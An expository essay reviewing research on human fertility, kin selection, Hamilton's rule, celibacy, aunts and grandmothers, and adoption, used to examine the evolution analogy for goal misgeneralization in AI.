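In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and three colleagues published an early test, *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?*, using data on 7,107 men living in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993. If low fertility increased fitness, men with moderate-sized families should have had the most grandchildren. They did not, although children from larger families got less education and earned less. Goodman and colleagues object that the sample was opportunistic and included only men.

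Their own study followed 13,672 of the babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. It used parish archives and national registers to trace them and all their registered biological descendants to the end of 2009. The cohort averaged 1.7 children, compared with 3.2 for their parents.

Having a small family helped children get ahead. Compared with people who grew up in families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower, earned less, and were much less likely to go to university. Part of the advantage persisted among the original parents' great-grandchildren. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off.

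None of this produced more descendants in the long run. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied that by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and added up the results. For instance, a grandchild expected to have two more children added ¼ × 2 = ½. Fitness measured this way rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had, even for the largest families. Someone with four children had roughly twice the long-term fitness of someone with two. Long-term fitness had a correlation of 0.84 with number of children and 0.97 with number of grandchildren.

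Great-grandchildren were a worse guide, at 0.73, because that generation was still incomplete. Families of lower social position had children younger, so by 2009 their generation of great-grandchildren was closer to complete. Goodman and colleagues warn against reading this as a lasting advantage. A line that has only 80% of the children it needs to replace itself shrinks to 41% of its original size in four generations, whether those take 100 or 120 years.

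Family size was not randomly assigned, however. Couples with better health or a stronger desire for family life may have had many children who themselves had many, which could hide a real disadvantage of having an extra sibling. Goodman and colleagues found the same straight line among people from higher and lower social positions, which addresses the most obvious confounder but not all of them. Still, a third child would have to reduce the number of children each sibling had by more than a third before parents who stopped at two had more grandchildren, and an effect that large would be hard to miss.

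The fitness measure counts only a person's own descendants. A childless aunt scores zero however much she helped her nieces, so help to relatives could in principle make up some of the difference.

### Status as a proxy

Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and standing, and to balance the number of their children against them, because until recently wealth and standing reliably led to surviving grandchildren. In modern economies, wages depend heavily on education, so parents can keep spending usefully on each child for a very long time, while nearly all children survive with or without the extra schooling. New technology has also raised what women can earn outside the home, and so the income they give up by staying home. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that modern people have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness.

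If Kaplan is right, small families are a much better human parallel to goal misgeneralization than eating too much ice cream, which looks like a lapse. The Swedish parents who had few children were competent, as their descendants' education shows. They were succeeding at something that used to lead to more descendants but no longer did.

### Quebec, where moderation paid

*The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (Galor and Klemp, 2014) examines whether the most fertile early inhabitants of Quebec left the most descendants, using a genealogy of 471,412 people from parish registers.

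Prosperous couples can afford both more children and better care for each, so a simple comparison of large and small families would mix the effect of family size with that of wealth. Galor and Klemp therefore looked for chance differences in fecundity, the capacity to have children. Couples in early Quebec married in order to have children, and few conceived before the wedding. The time between the wedding and the first birth depended partly on luck. Galor and Klemp compared siblings for whom this interval differed, adjusting for factors such as age at marriage, year of birth and literacy. Their main sample was 3,798 people born in the province between 1620 and 1685, whose descendants they counted for four generations.

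The people who had the most descendants had their first child 65 weeks after marrying, compared with a median of 53. Galor and Klemp compared them with people who had their first child after 38 weeks, about as soon as a full-term pregnancy allows. The slower group had 0.3 fewer children on average, but 0.4 more grandchildren and 15.7 more great-great-grandchildren. Their children were more likely to survive and marry, married younger, and more often learned to read and write. The version that *Nature Ecology & Evolution* published in 2019 gives different estimates, but people with moderate fecundity again had the most descendants.

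These results contain almost no information about modern couples who choose to stop at two children. People in the sample averaged 9.7 children, and the ideal delay meant having about a third of a child fewer. "Moderate" here means something like nine or ten children instead of slightly more.

*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* (Labuda, Harding and colleagues, 2022) traces the descendants of Quebec's settlers down to people who married between 1931 and 1960. The number of a couple's children who married best predicted how many descendants the couple had by then. This is compatible with Galor and Klemp's finding, because a couple with ten births and four married children counts as four, so the count already reflects any harm that having many siblings did to a child's chances of marrying.

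### Why Quebec and Uppsala differ

Survival is probably the most important difference. People in the Quebec sample had 9.7 children on average, of whom only 4.6 (48%) lived to 40. If having one fewer child had raised each remaining child's chance of living to 40 from 48% to 58%, a couple would have had five survivors instead of 4.6. Almost all of a modern Swedish couple's children will grow up anyway, so having two instead of three means a third fewer children with almost no gain in survival.

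Childhood advantages also affected later reproduction differently in the two populations. In Quebec, better-provided children married younger and so had more years in which to have children. In Uppsala, sons of higher-status parents had more children, mainly because fewer of them stayed childless, but this advantage was gone a generation later. Descendants of higher-status parents also started their families later.

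Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In landless families, additional births added less and less to a mother's fitness, because a smaller share of her children survived to breed. The study found no such decline in landowning families. Most people in today's rich countries have more resources than those landowners had, so the Finnish results, too, suggest that more children would now mean more descendants.

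The studies differ in method as well as period, so a modern study that used chance differences in fecundity would be a fairer comparison. But nothing in the Quebec results suggests that having a very small family increases the number of descendants.

### What a count of births leaves out

A population register is good evidence of people's reproductive performance but provides hardly any evidence of their motives. It would contain the same entry for three women with one child each, even if one wanted an only child, another wanted three but met her partner at 38, and the third spent years in fertility treatment hoping for a second.

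Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) used surveys to compare how many children women born in the early 1970s intended to have, when they were 20 to 24, with how many women of the same generation had by about 40. In the United States and all nineteen European countries studied, women had fewer children on average than they had intended, and more were childless than had intended to be. In most countries, the shortfall was largest among highly educated women.

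In Japan, childlessness rose from 14.3% of men born in 1943–47 to 39.9% of those born in 1971–75, and from 11.6% to 27.6% of women, according to *Salaries, degrees, and babies*. Those figures alone do not show how many of these people wanted children.

Unwanted childlessness lowers fitness, but it also goes against what people want, so it is poor evidence that they prefer other things to children. It doesn't account for most of the shortfall in fitness, though. People in rich countries usually say they want about two children. If everyone had the family they intended, many populations would come close to replacing themselves, but most parents would still be giving up fitness, because in the Uppsala data larger families were associated with more descendants across the whole range of family sizes.

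Large families are not good evidence that people wanted descendants either. Quebec's settlers had nearly ten children each, but they may have wanted marriage, sex, help on the farm or the approval of the Church rather than descendants.

### Birth control before modern contraception

People limited births long before they had reliable contraceptive devices, although Yudkowsky dates the break between human behaviour and fitness to a late burst of technology that included contraception, and Soares uses condoms as his example. Women in north-western Europe commonly married in their mid-twenties, and a tenth or more never married. Long breastfeeding delays the next conception. Couples also used abstinence, withdrawal and abortion, and some peoples, like the Ayoreo, practised infanticide.

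Some limits on births probably served fitness. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays their next pregnancy. Spacing births can leave a woman with more surviving children. But once fertility began its long decline, most couples stopped for good after two or three children, while still young and well fed, which is different from spacing births.

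These populations lowered their fertility largely without modern contraceptives. French couples did so mainly by withdrawal. White women in the United States had about seven children on average in 1800 and about three and a half in 1900, sixty years before the pill went on sale there. The Uppsala cohort averaged 1.7 children, and even its youngest members were in their mid-thirties when the pill reached Sweden in the 1960s.

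Couples could keep their families small for as long as people had known that sex leads to pregnancy. Modern contraception made this easier, but fertility began to decline when more couples wanted small families or thought they could not afford more children. Contraception is therefore a poor choice for the distribution shift in the evolution argument. Falling child mortality and the rising value of schooling fit Kaplan's account better, and both changed what people gained from a small family before they had a reliable way to plan one.

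## Family studies: whether childless people make up for it by helping relatives

A person who has one fewer child must cause a brother or sister to have two more to make up for it, because a niece or nephew counts half as much as one's own child. The number is higher for more distant relatives.

| Who has the extra child | Helper's relatedness to that child | Extra births that make up for one child forgone |
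|---|---|---|
| Helper's parents | ½ | 1 |
| Full brother or sister | ¼ | 2 |
| Son or daughter | ¼ | 2 |
| Half-brother or half-sister | ⅛ | 4 |
| First cousin | 1/16 | 8 |

Help that keeps a relative's child alive adds to the helper's inclusive fitness in the same way as help that leads to an extra birth. Unrelated adopted children don't add to it.

This requirement is hard to meet where families are small. A woman who could have had two children but has none makes up for it only if her help leads to four extra nieces and nephews. If her only brother would have had two children without her help, he must have six with it.

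### Why help cannot raise the average

A few childless people might meet this condition, but a large share of a population cannot. Suppose that 25 women in every 100 are childless and the other 75 have two children each, which makes 150 births. For the childless women to fully make up for giving up two children each, their help would have to account for 100 of those births. Without it, the mothers would have averaged 0.67 children each.

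The average inclusive fitness of a whole population is, in fact, never higher than its average number of births, provided that relatives on balance help one another more than they hinder. Let B be the average number of births per person, and H the part of B that people owe to relatives' help. Hamilton's method takes H away from the parents and credits it to the helpers, weighted by their relatedness to the parents, r. Average inclusive fitness is then

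B − H + rH = B − (1 − r)H

This is less than B because r is less than 1. But it equals B if nobody's births depend on help, or if we follow Wild and West and leave ordinary help in the baseline.

In the earlier example, a woman's help let her sister raise four children instead of two. The sisters average two children each, but their inclusive fitness averages 1.5, because the helper's is 1 and her sister's is 2.

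The US rate of 1.6 births per woman already includes every child born because a relative helped the parents, for example by babysitting or paying the rent. Counting this help can show that a particular childless person did well by evolution's standard, but it cannot show that a population with very few births is doing better than its birth rate suggests.

### Tibetan families with a monk

Buddhist monks are the best-documented group of people who might make up for having no children by helping relatives. In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues studied Amdo Tibetan farmers and herders in Gansu, western China, where parents until recently often sent a son to the local monastery for life. In 2017 the team surveyed 530 households in 21 villages and recorded 268 living monks.

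Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as only sons. Their wives had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Monks don't inherit, so the most likely explanation is that their married brothers get more of the family's land and herds. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers.

Micheletti and colleagues built a model to work out who gains from such an arrangement. Let c be what the monk loses in chances to reproduce, and b what his lay brothers gain. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so selection favours parents who send a boy to the monastery whenever b > c. The boy is related to his brother by only ½, so for him the condition is stricter:

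b(½ − k) > c(1 − k)

Here k is the boy's average relatedness to the other men of his birthplace, reduced to allow for those who move away. If all men leave home to marry, k is zero and the brothers must gain more than twice what the monk loses. If k is 0.1, they must gain more than 2.25 times his loss, because part of their gain is taken from other relatives.

When b lies between the two thresholds, parents gain from a vow that lowers their son's inclusive fitness. According to the paper's abstract, selection can favour celibacy only if parents decide, although the model itself allows a low level of it when boys choose for themselves. In the model, selection never favours celibacy if its only effect is to take a man out of the competition for wives, because unrelated men benefit from his absence as well. His own brothers have to gain something extra, and that advantage shrinks as more families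 have a monk.

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that the data didn't show b to be larger than c. If two lay brothers have the average number of children each, together they have 2 times the average. One monk and one brother with 1.75 times the average fall short of that. With three sons the family does come out ahead, at 3.5 against 3, but the government has limited families in the area to three children since the late 1980s, so few have three sons.

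They also doubted the result about grandchildren, because the comparison group included fathers with only one son, who hardly ever have a monk in the family since first-born sons seldom become monks. In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis for the 236 men with at least two sons. The estimate barely changed, at 1.14 times as many grandchildren, but the 95% confidence interval now ran from 0.86 to 1.51, so the data fit a loss as well as a gain. Micheletti and colleagues add that parents should gain nothing once the custom has reached its equilibrium, and they think it probably has. That is correct as theory, but it means neither a gain nor the absence of one would count against their explanation.

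Their reply also contains the figures for a rough check of Hamilton's rule. Among men who were not monks and had a brother, first-borns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45. In families with a first-born son and exactly one younger brother, the first-born had 1.59 times as many children if that brother was a monk. So becoming a monk reduces a man's own number of children by about 0.45 and increases his brother's by about 0.64.

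The parents come out ahead, because the gain of 0.64 from the first-born's extra children is more than the loss of 0.45 from the monk's having none. The monk loses overall, because his brother's children are worth half as much to him as his own, which reduces the gain to 0.32. This is the conflict the model describes, but the numbers are too imprecise to confirm it. The parents break even if the first-born has 1.42 times as many children, and the monk breaks even if the first-born has 1.83 times as many. The confidence interval for the estimate of 1.59 runs from 1.12 to 2.27, which includes both values.

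There are also errors in both directions. Some of the men were still in their teens or twenties in 2017, and younger brothers had had less time to start families, so 0.45 probably understates what a monk gives up. But the three-child limit may have kept monks' brothers from having more children.

Tibetan parents say they sent a son to a monastery to gain religious merit, because a lama had advised them to send a sick boy if he recovered, or because they could not support another child or did not want to split the herd. None of these reasons is about having more descendants. The boys were usually seven to ten years old when they were sent. So even if every monk in Gansu raised his parents' fitness, the monks would be poor examples of people who gave up having children in order to have more nephews.

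In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) looked for the same pattern in 352 societies. Celibacy was more common under monogamy and, less certainly, where families pass on land. Among societies with celibacy, those where the groom's family pays for the wedding were more likely to have monks rather than nuns, with a 93% probability that the effect runs in the predicted direction. That fits the idea that parents use monasteries to reduce competition among their sons. But the study compared customs and didn't count nephews, so it can't show whether the monks' relatives gained enough to make up for the monks' childlessness.

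### Samoan fa'afafine

In Samoa, fa'afafine are feminine males who are attracted to men and have a recognised place in society. They rarely have children. Some biologists have proposed that genes for such attraction persist because carriers help their relatives reproduce. *Kin selection and male androphilia in Samoan fa'afafine* tested this by comparing fa'afafine's altruism with that of men attracted to women.

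In several studies, fa'afafine have reported more willingness to help nieces and nephews than either Samoan women or men attracted to women. *An Adaptive Cognitive Dissociation Between Willingness to Help Kin and Nonkin* found that this willingness was less closely tied to willingness to help unrelated children among fa'afafine than in the other two groups, so it is not just a general fondness for children. Something similar may occur among the Zapotec of southern Mexico. ProSocial World (2026) reports that sisters of muxes, another recognised group, say they get more help with childcare than women whose brothers are heterosexual.

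Studies in industrial societies have not found that gay men give their relatives extra help. Rahman and Hull (2005), in *An empirical test of the kin selection hypothesis for male homosexuality*, gave questionnaires to 60 gay and 60 heterosexual men in England and found no significant difference in their general attachment to their families. According to *Fecundity of Paternal and Maternal Non-Parental Female Relatives*, an earlier American study by Bobrow and Bailey also found no extra support for kin, and later work in Eastern and Western industrial countries agreed.

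Even the Samoan results show only that the help goes in the predicted direction. Samoan women have about four children on average, so a fa'afafine with none would need to be responsible for roughly eight extra nieces and nephews to match their genetic contribution. Willingness to babysit or pay school fees falls far short of that. Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the American study, told Scienceline that the Samoan science was strong but "The math still isn't there." *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence* is also cautious about treating the Samoan pattern as a general explanation.

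Counting relatives' children doesn't settle whether childless people make up for having none by helping relatives. *Offspring Production among the Extended Relatives of Samoan Men and Fa'afafine* reports that fa'afafine's female relatives on both sides have more children, but a fa'afafine can't have caused any birth that came before they were old enough to help. The paper suggests a different explanation, that some genes both raise fertility in women and make men attracted to men. Large families might also simply produce more fa'afafine.

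### Childless aunts and uncles in Finland

Parish registers allow a more direct test, because they record whether nieces and nephews survived. Nitsch, Faurie and Lummaa (2014), in *Alloparenting in humans*, followed 4,145 Finnish children born between 1750 and 1900 from birth to age 15. For each year, they counted the childless adult aunts and uncles living in the child's parish and estimated how that number was related to the child's chance of surviving the year. They adjusted for the family's social class, the number of living siblings, and whether the parents and grandmothers were alive.

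If childless adults anywhere made up for having no children by helping relatives, those in this population should have. More than a quarter of the children died before age 15, so there were many deaths to prevent. Most people stayed in the parish where they were born, and over half of the children had a childless aunt or uncle nearby for part of their childhood.

Most of these relatives made no detectable difference. Boys did slightly worse with young childless uncles around, and girls seemed to do slightly worse with older childless aunts. Only girls with a childless uncle over 31 did better, with 1.25 times the odds of surviving each year.

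Since 28% of girls died before 15, an uncle who made a niece's odds of survival 1.25 times as high in every year would raise her chance of reaching that age from 72% to about 77%. A child of his own would also have had about a 72% chance, and would have been twice as closely related to him as a niece, so he needed 1.44 extra surviving nieces to make up for not having one. At five extra survivors per hundred, that would take about thirty nieces, all growing up near him. At the top of the confidence interval, 1.52, it would take about seventeen. Even if he had prevented every death, he would have needed about five.

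The register records who lived nearby, not who helped. An uncle's work might have let his sister have more children as well as keep them alive, but this study didn't measure whether she had more. It also counted people as childless if they had no children at the time. Nearly half of the older group later had children, so many of them may have been saving for a farm and a wedding. Nitsch and colleagues suggest that unmarried adults in the household ate about as much as their work brought in, and that uncles and nephews competed for the same land. They point to Malawi, where children were less likely to survive when their mother's sisters were present in families where women owned the property, but more likely to in families where men did.

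Childless people in rich countries help relatives more than parents do. *Childlessness and Investment in Nieces, Nephews, Aunts and Uncles in Finland* (Tanskanen, 2014) found that, in a sample of 601 younger women, those without children were more likely than mothers to invest in their nieces and nephews. But hardly any of these nieces and nephews would have died without their aunt's help, so helping raises her inclusive fitness only if it leads her siblings, or later her nieces and nephews, to have more children.

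A relative's help may also replace help that someone else would have given. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Dunbar's *Altruism among siblings vs. friends in a contemporary affluent population* reports that 45.5% of Finns received help with childcare from siblings and 36.7% from friends. If a friend would have looked after the children anyway, the aunt who did so caused no extra births, so even generous and constant help may have no benefit under Hamilton's rule.

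### Grandmothers

Hamilton's rule is much easier for grandmothers to satisfy. A woman past menopause can't have another child, so helping her daughter takes almost nothing away from her own reproduction, and nearly any benefit to her grandchildren is enough. The rule is harder to satisfy when explaining why women evolved to stop bearing children decades before they die. For that, a woman's help has to produce two extra grandchildren for each child she could still have had.

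*Offspring fertility and grandchild survival enhanced by maternal grandmothers* (Chapman, Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2021) used registers from pre-industrial Finland and found that women had higher fertility if their mothers were alive. These women's children were also more likely to survive, but only between the ages of two and five, and only if the maternal grandmother lived nearby.

Grandmothers could also become a burden. Chapman, Pettay and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-reproductive Lifespan in Women*, found that the benefits of having a grandmother faded as she aged and her health declined. Children who shared a house with an old paternal grandmother were less likely to survive. In such a household, the benefit b in Hamilton's rule is negative, so no degree of relatedness can satisfy the rule.

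Modern conditions then removed most of the remaining benefit of helping relatives. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* (Chapman and Lummaa, 2024) compared the periods before, during and after the fall in Finnish birth and death rates, using records of 27,204 children aged two to five. Before industrialisation, the lives of grandmothers and grandchildren overlapped by less than ten years on average. The overlap was far longer afterwards, but grandmothers' effect on child survival shrank as child mortality fell.

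Grandmothers may still affect births. After the demographic transition, women with a living mother or mother-in-law continued to have shorter gaps between children, though Chapman and Lummaa stress that the association may not be causal. But *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* found that, across many countries, women in such households had fewer children, perhaps because couples who can't afford their own home also put off having children.

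Among the helpers studied, the evidence that helping satisfies Hamilton's rule is strongest for grandmothers. But they all had at least one child, so they are not making up for childlessness.

### How much pain a cousin is worth

Registers can't show why anyone helped. In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) tried to measure people's willingness to suffer for relatives. They asked volunteers to hold a sitting position against a wall, without a chair, for as long as they could. This soon hurts, and the pain gets much worse after about 100 seconds. In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p per 20 seconds for a different recipient each day. The students knew in advance who would get the money, and the experimenters posted the cheque.

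The students held on longest for themselves, for less time for a parent or sibling, and for less still for relatives such as aunts, nephews and grandparents. They held on no longer for those relatives than for cousins, who are half as closely related. In further experiments, including some with Zulu participants in South Africa, people also made more effort for closer kin, although *Kinship and altruism* notes that effort did not rise in a perfectly straight line with relatedness.

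Hamilton's rule doesn't require effort to rise in a straight line with relatedness. A student who valued a sister's 40p at half of their own would stop when the next 20 seconds hurt more than that was worth. Because the pain climbs so steeply, they might stop only a little earlier than they would for 40p of their own. The experiment confirms the predicted direction but can't test the rule's threshold, because b and c are numbers of offspring, and sore thighs and a few pounds don't change how many children anyone has.

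Family studies do show that people make some sacrifices to put a relative's welfare above a stranger's. Affection seems to explain much of this preference. *Going That Extra Mile* (Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar, 2013) found that people travel further to see closer relatives. Among distant relatives, emotional closeness accounted for the whole difference. People still travelled further to see parents, children and siblings after the study controlled for emotional closeness, which may reflect duty, habit or a kind of attachment that its questions didn't measure.

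None of this is evidence that people want their relatives to have more children. A test of that would have to vary the recipient's prospects of having children while keeping relatedness the same, for instance by comparing a sister who hopes for a baby with one who has been sterilised. Madsen and colleagues limited the recipients to ages 16 to 45, so they could not test whether students would endure less for a mother past menopause. Tanskanen's survey is a little closer to such a test. Childless women gave more than mothers did to nieces and nephews but not to aunts and uncles, who are just as closely related and have fewer births ahead of them. But this could also be because small children need more care than aunts do and childless women have more time to provide it.

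## Adoption and donor conception: raising unrelated children and passing up cheap offspring

A couple who privately adopt a newborn in the United States usually spend tens of thousands of dollars, then about twenty years raising a child related to neither of them. Sperm banks pay donors, who could each have a dozen children raised at other people's expense, but few men apply. People who make the evolution argument cite both facts, because someone who wanted descendants would rather pay to donate sperm than pay to raise a stranger's child.

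Hamilton's rule favours no sacrifice for someone unrelated, so it can't explain why people adopt strangers' children. In many societies, however, adopters are usually not strangers.

### Adoption among relatives

Adoption is very common on some Pacific islands. Eisenberg reports in *The Adoption Paradox* that adoptees made up 27% of the population on Bellona in the Solomon Islands and 52% on Kapingamarangi in the Caroline Islands.

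In 1976 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used such customs to argue against kin selection. He reasoned that if parents routinely hand their children over to others, genetic closeness can't determine who looks after whom. Hawkes (1983), in *Kin selection and culture*, quotes his broader claim that human kinship systems "never conform to biological coefficients of relationship". She agrees that kinship is cultural and differs from genetic relatedness. But she argues, using data on who helped in whose garden in a New Guinea community, that kin selection still explains a good deal about how people organise their lives. Sahlins also objected that many peoples have no words for fractions, so they could hardly calculate r. Richard Dawkins replied that they don't need to, just as a snail grows a shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms.

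Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024) write in *Stepfamilies, adoption and other forms of the family in hunter-gatherers* that anthropologists who argued as Sahlins did tended to assume adopters were unrelated to the child. In 1980 Joan Silk checked this assumption against records from 11 societies in Oceania and found that most adopters were close relatives, such as grandparents, aunts and uncles. Parents with both adopted and biological children favoured the biological ones when dividing their land.

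Silk then found the same preference for relatives in the Arctic, where 25% to 70% of Inuit children can expect to spend part of their childhood in an adoptive family. Inuit parents choose the adopters carefully, partly because they worry about how others will treat the child. They usually prefer close kin, but also consider families who have ritual standing or whom they would like as allies.

Silk's results answer Sahlins, but they don't show that these adoptions satisfied Hamilton's rule. A woman who adopts her sister's son is related to him by ¼, and her husband is usually not related to him at all. Adopting him increases her inclusive fitness only if it has some effect, such as making him more likely to survive or allowing her sister to have another baby. Suppose he had a 70% chance of growing up with his mother and has a 90% chance with his aunt. Because he is half as closely related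 to his aunt as her own child would be, the gain of 0.2 is equivalent to a tenth of a surviving child of her own. Adopting him therefore increases her inclusive fitness if she has no children, but reduces it by much more than a tenth of a child if she has one fewer herself as a result.

In some places, childless couples adopt more often than other couples. Damas (1983), in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines*, found that adoption on Pingelap Atoll followed the rate of childlessness. But he also cites a study of another atoll, Namoluk, where adoption and fertility were both higher than in the Truk lagoon.

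Hewlett and colleagues searched ethnographic files on 21 hunter-gatherer cultures and found adoption in all but one. The files described how adoptive parents treated the children in eight of these cultures, and in seven of the eight, parents treated adopted children the same as their own. Hamilton's rule would not predict equal treatment, but these reports may describe the ideal better than the practice. An anthropologist interviewed Hadza adults in Tanzania, and nearly all of them said that stepfathers felt the same about stepchildren as about their own children. But the eight stepfathers he observed played with their own children more than with their stepchildren and looked after them more.

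### Squirrels that adopt

Red squirrels offer a comparison with an animal that has no concept of fitness. In the Yukon they live alone, defend their territories all year and rarely touch another adult except to mate. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) covers 2,230 litters over 19 years and reports five females that nursed another mother's pup until it was weaned. All five were relatives of the pup, although most of the nursing females nearby were not. The probability of this happening by chance was 1%. In 29 other litters, the mother died with a nursing female nearby, but no pup was adopted. Only two of those litters had a nursing relative nearby.

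To apply Hamilton's rule, Gorrell and colleagues used their records to estimate how a pup's chance of surviving until spring falls as its litter grows. The benefit, b, is the orphan's chance of survival in its new nest, assuming it would otherwise die. The cost, c, is the number of her own pups the adopting female can expect to lose, multiplied by ½, her relatedness to them.

For a female with three pups, adopting an orphan related to her by ⅛ would lower each pup's chance of survival from about 28.3% to 24.8%, a loss to her of ½ × 3 × 0.035, or 0.053. The orphan would gain 0.248, an eighth of which is 0.031. This is less than her loss, so she should refuse, and the two females in this position did. The table gives the losses and gains for all seven cases, calculated the same way.

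| Female's own pups | Relatedness to orphan | rb | c | Did she adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (she had just lost her litter) | ⅛ | 0.044 | 0 | Yes |
| None (she had just lost her litter) | ¼ | 0.088 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 (two females) | ⅛ | 0.035 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.078 | 0.070 | Yes |
| 3 (two females) | ⅛ | 0.031 | 0.053 | No |

Every case fits the rule, but some only narrowly. For the females with two pups, rb exceeds c by just 0.0002. The female with four pups fits only because a genetic test put her relatedness to the orphan at 0.37. The family tree puts it at ¼, which is a minimum because the tree traces descent only through mothers, and at ¼ the rule predicts that she would refuse. The two females who refused might also have been more closely related to the orphan than the family tree shows, and above about 0.21 the rule predicts that they would adopt. So the study is good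 evidence that these squirrels adopt only kin, but much weaker evidence that they adopt exactly when rb exceeds c.

The females also don't seem to recognise the pups themselves. When researchers moved pups between nests, foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female recognises the orphan's mother, perhaps by her calls, before the mother dies. But in playback experiments by Shonfield et al. (2017), squirrels responded no differently to the calls of kin than to those of non-kin.

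A squirrel can therefore do well by evolution's objective without knowing what it is, as long as nobody puts a stranger's pup in her nest. If somebody does, she raises it, but perhaps only because she mistakes it for her own. Adoptive parents know that the child is not theirs by birth, so their choice is evidence about what they want.

### Adopting a stranger's child

Hewlett and colleagues report that between 2% and 4% of American families have an adopted child, and cite a 2002 estimate that step-parents and relatives account for just over half of adoptions. *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?* (Segal, Li and colleagues, 2015) puts the unrelated share of recent adoptions at 59%. Such estimates vary with the kinds of adoption they include, and the United States keeps no complete count. Its best official figures are for foster care. Families adopted about 50,000 children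 from foster care in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly one for every seventy births, and relatives adopted about a third of these children.

Adoption from abroad is the most striking case because the child often comes from another continent, but it has nearly disappeared. Americans adopted almost 23,000 foreign children in 2004 and fewer than 1,300 in 2023. China, where Eisenberg and his wife adopted their daughter, ended its programme in 2024.

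So few people in rich countries adopt strangers' children that it hardly affects how well people there do by evolution's standard. Small families matter far more. Adoption is useful mainly as evidence about motives, and that evidence is mixed. In a 2007 US government survey, about half of adoptive parents gave infertility as a reason for adopting. Many had presumably tried to have a child of their own first. Nearly 96,000 American babies born in 2023 were conceived by IVF, which is expensive, often fails and usually gives at least one parent a genetic child. Eisenberg admits that before the adoption he was unsettled by the thought of taking his genes to the grave. His wife had lost her ovaries and uterus to cancer, and he says they might well have seized on a medical solution if there had been one.

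Many people do care whether a child is genetically theirs. But this can't be what matters most to most of them, because when they can't have a genetic child, they go to great trouble to become parents another way. Eisenberg says he can't imagine loving a biological child more. People have to guess how they would feel in Soares's thought experiment about children without their parents' genomes, whereas adoptive parents know from experience.

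Segal and colleagues describe the adoption of strangers' children as probably a "misfiring" of an evolved desire for offspring, in a world where unusually many unrelated children are available. Eisenberg reports that a biologist compared it to the taste for salt, which was healthy on the savanna but is less so now that salty food is easy to buy. Eisenberg doubts this theory. He asks why, if people would love any baby, some of our ancestors didn't leave theirs outside a stranger's cave for the stranger to raise. He also asks why his own relatives, who already had children and grandchildren, doted on his daughter too.

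The first objection is probably the easier to answer. A baby left with strangers was likely to die, and in a small band everybody would know whose baby it was. If nearly all the babies who needed a home belonged to kin, tenderness towards any baby in one's care would have served fitness well enough. The relatives' devotion also fits, since the same tenderness would have served the fitness of grandparents and aunts. The hunter-gatherer records do count against a stronger version of the theory, in which adoption itself is new. The change is that the children available for adoption are no longer nearly all kin.

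Adoption is a closer human parallel to goal misgeneralization than contraception is. Adoptive parents do everything that parental love led their ancestors to do, and do it well, but the child is unrelated to them, so this care cannot raise their fitness through the child.

### How much adoptive parents give

The sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) used a national survey of American first graders to test whether adoptive parents invest less in their children, as they should if parental love depended on shared genes. Families with two adoptive parents spent more money and time on their children than other families did, including those with two biological parents. Much of the difference arose because adoptive parents were richer and better educated. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the two kinds of family invested about equally, though adoptive parents still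 did more of some things, such as playing games and building things with their children.

One explanation is that adoptive parents try to make up for the missing biological tie and the stigma that goes with it. Another is that agencies screen applicants, and people who persist through the process want children very much. Comparing children within the same family removes this selection effect, because the parents are the same.

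Kyle Gibson (2009) compared adopted and biological children in American families that had both, and found that parents invested more in the adopted ones, especially in their education. The adopted children were also more likely to have been arrested, to have received public assistance and to have needed treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems. Gibson concluded that parents give more to the child who needs more, not to the one they prefer. *Parental investment on adopted children* (Pontikos 2009) suggests other reasons for the worse outcomes, such as bad experiences before the adoption and genetic differences that make parent and child harder to match.

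In other comparisons within families, adopted children fared worse on some measures. In American time diaries from 2007 to 2018, parents spent less time each day with an adopted child than with that child's non-adopted siblings. In nine cases out of ten they sent the children to the same type of school, private or public, but when they didn't, the adopted child was less likely to go to a private one. Segal and colleagues studied 41 pairs of siblings who were nearly the same age, one adopted and one biological. Parents rated the adopted child higher on unfavourable traits, but not lower on favourable ones.

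Parents may therefore favour their biological children somewhat, as kin selection predicts. But the theory predicts a much larger difference in care than this, and all these parents give their children a great deal.

### Men who don't donate

Sperm donation is the reverse case, in which a man has genetic children without raising them. In Britain, a donor at a licensed clinic can help up to ten families. If each has one or two children, he will have around fifteen, about ten times the average. The clinic pays him around £45 a visit, and he has no legal or financial duties to the children, though they can learn his identity at 18. Women can donate eggs too, but this takes more effort, with weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation.

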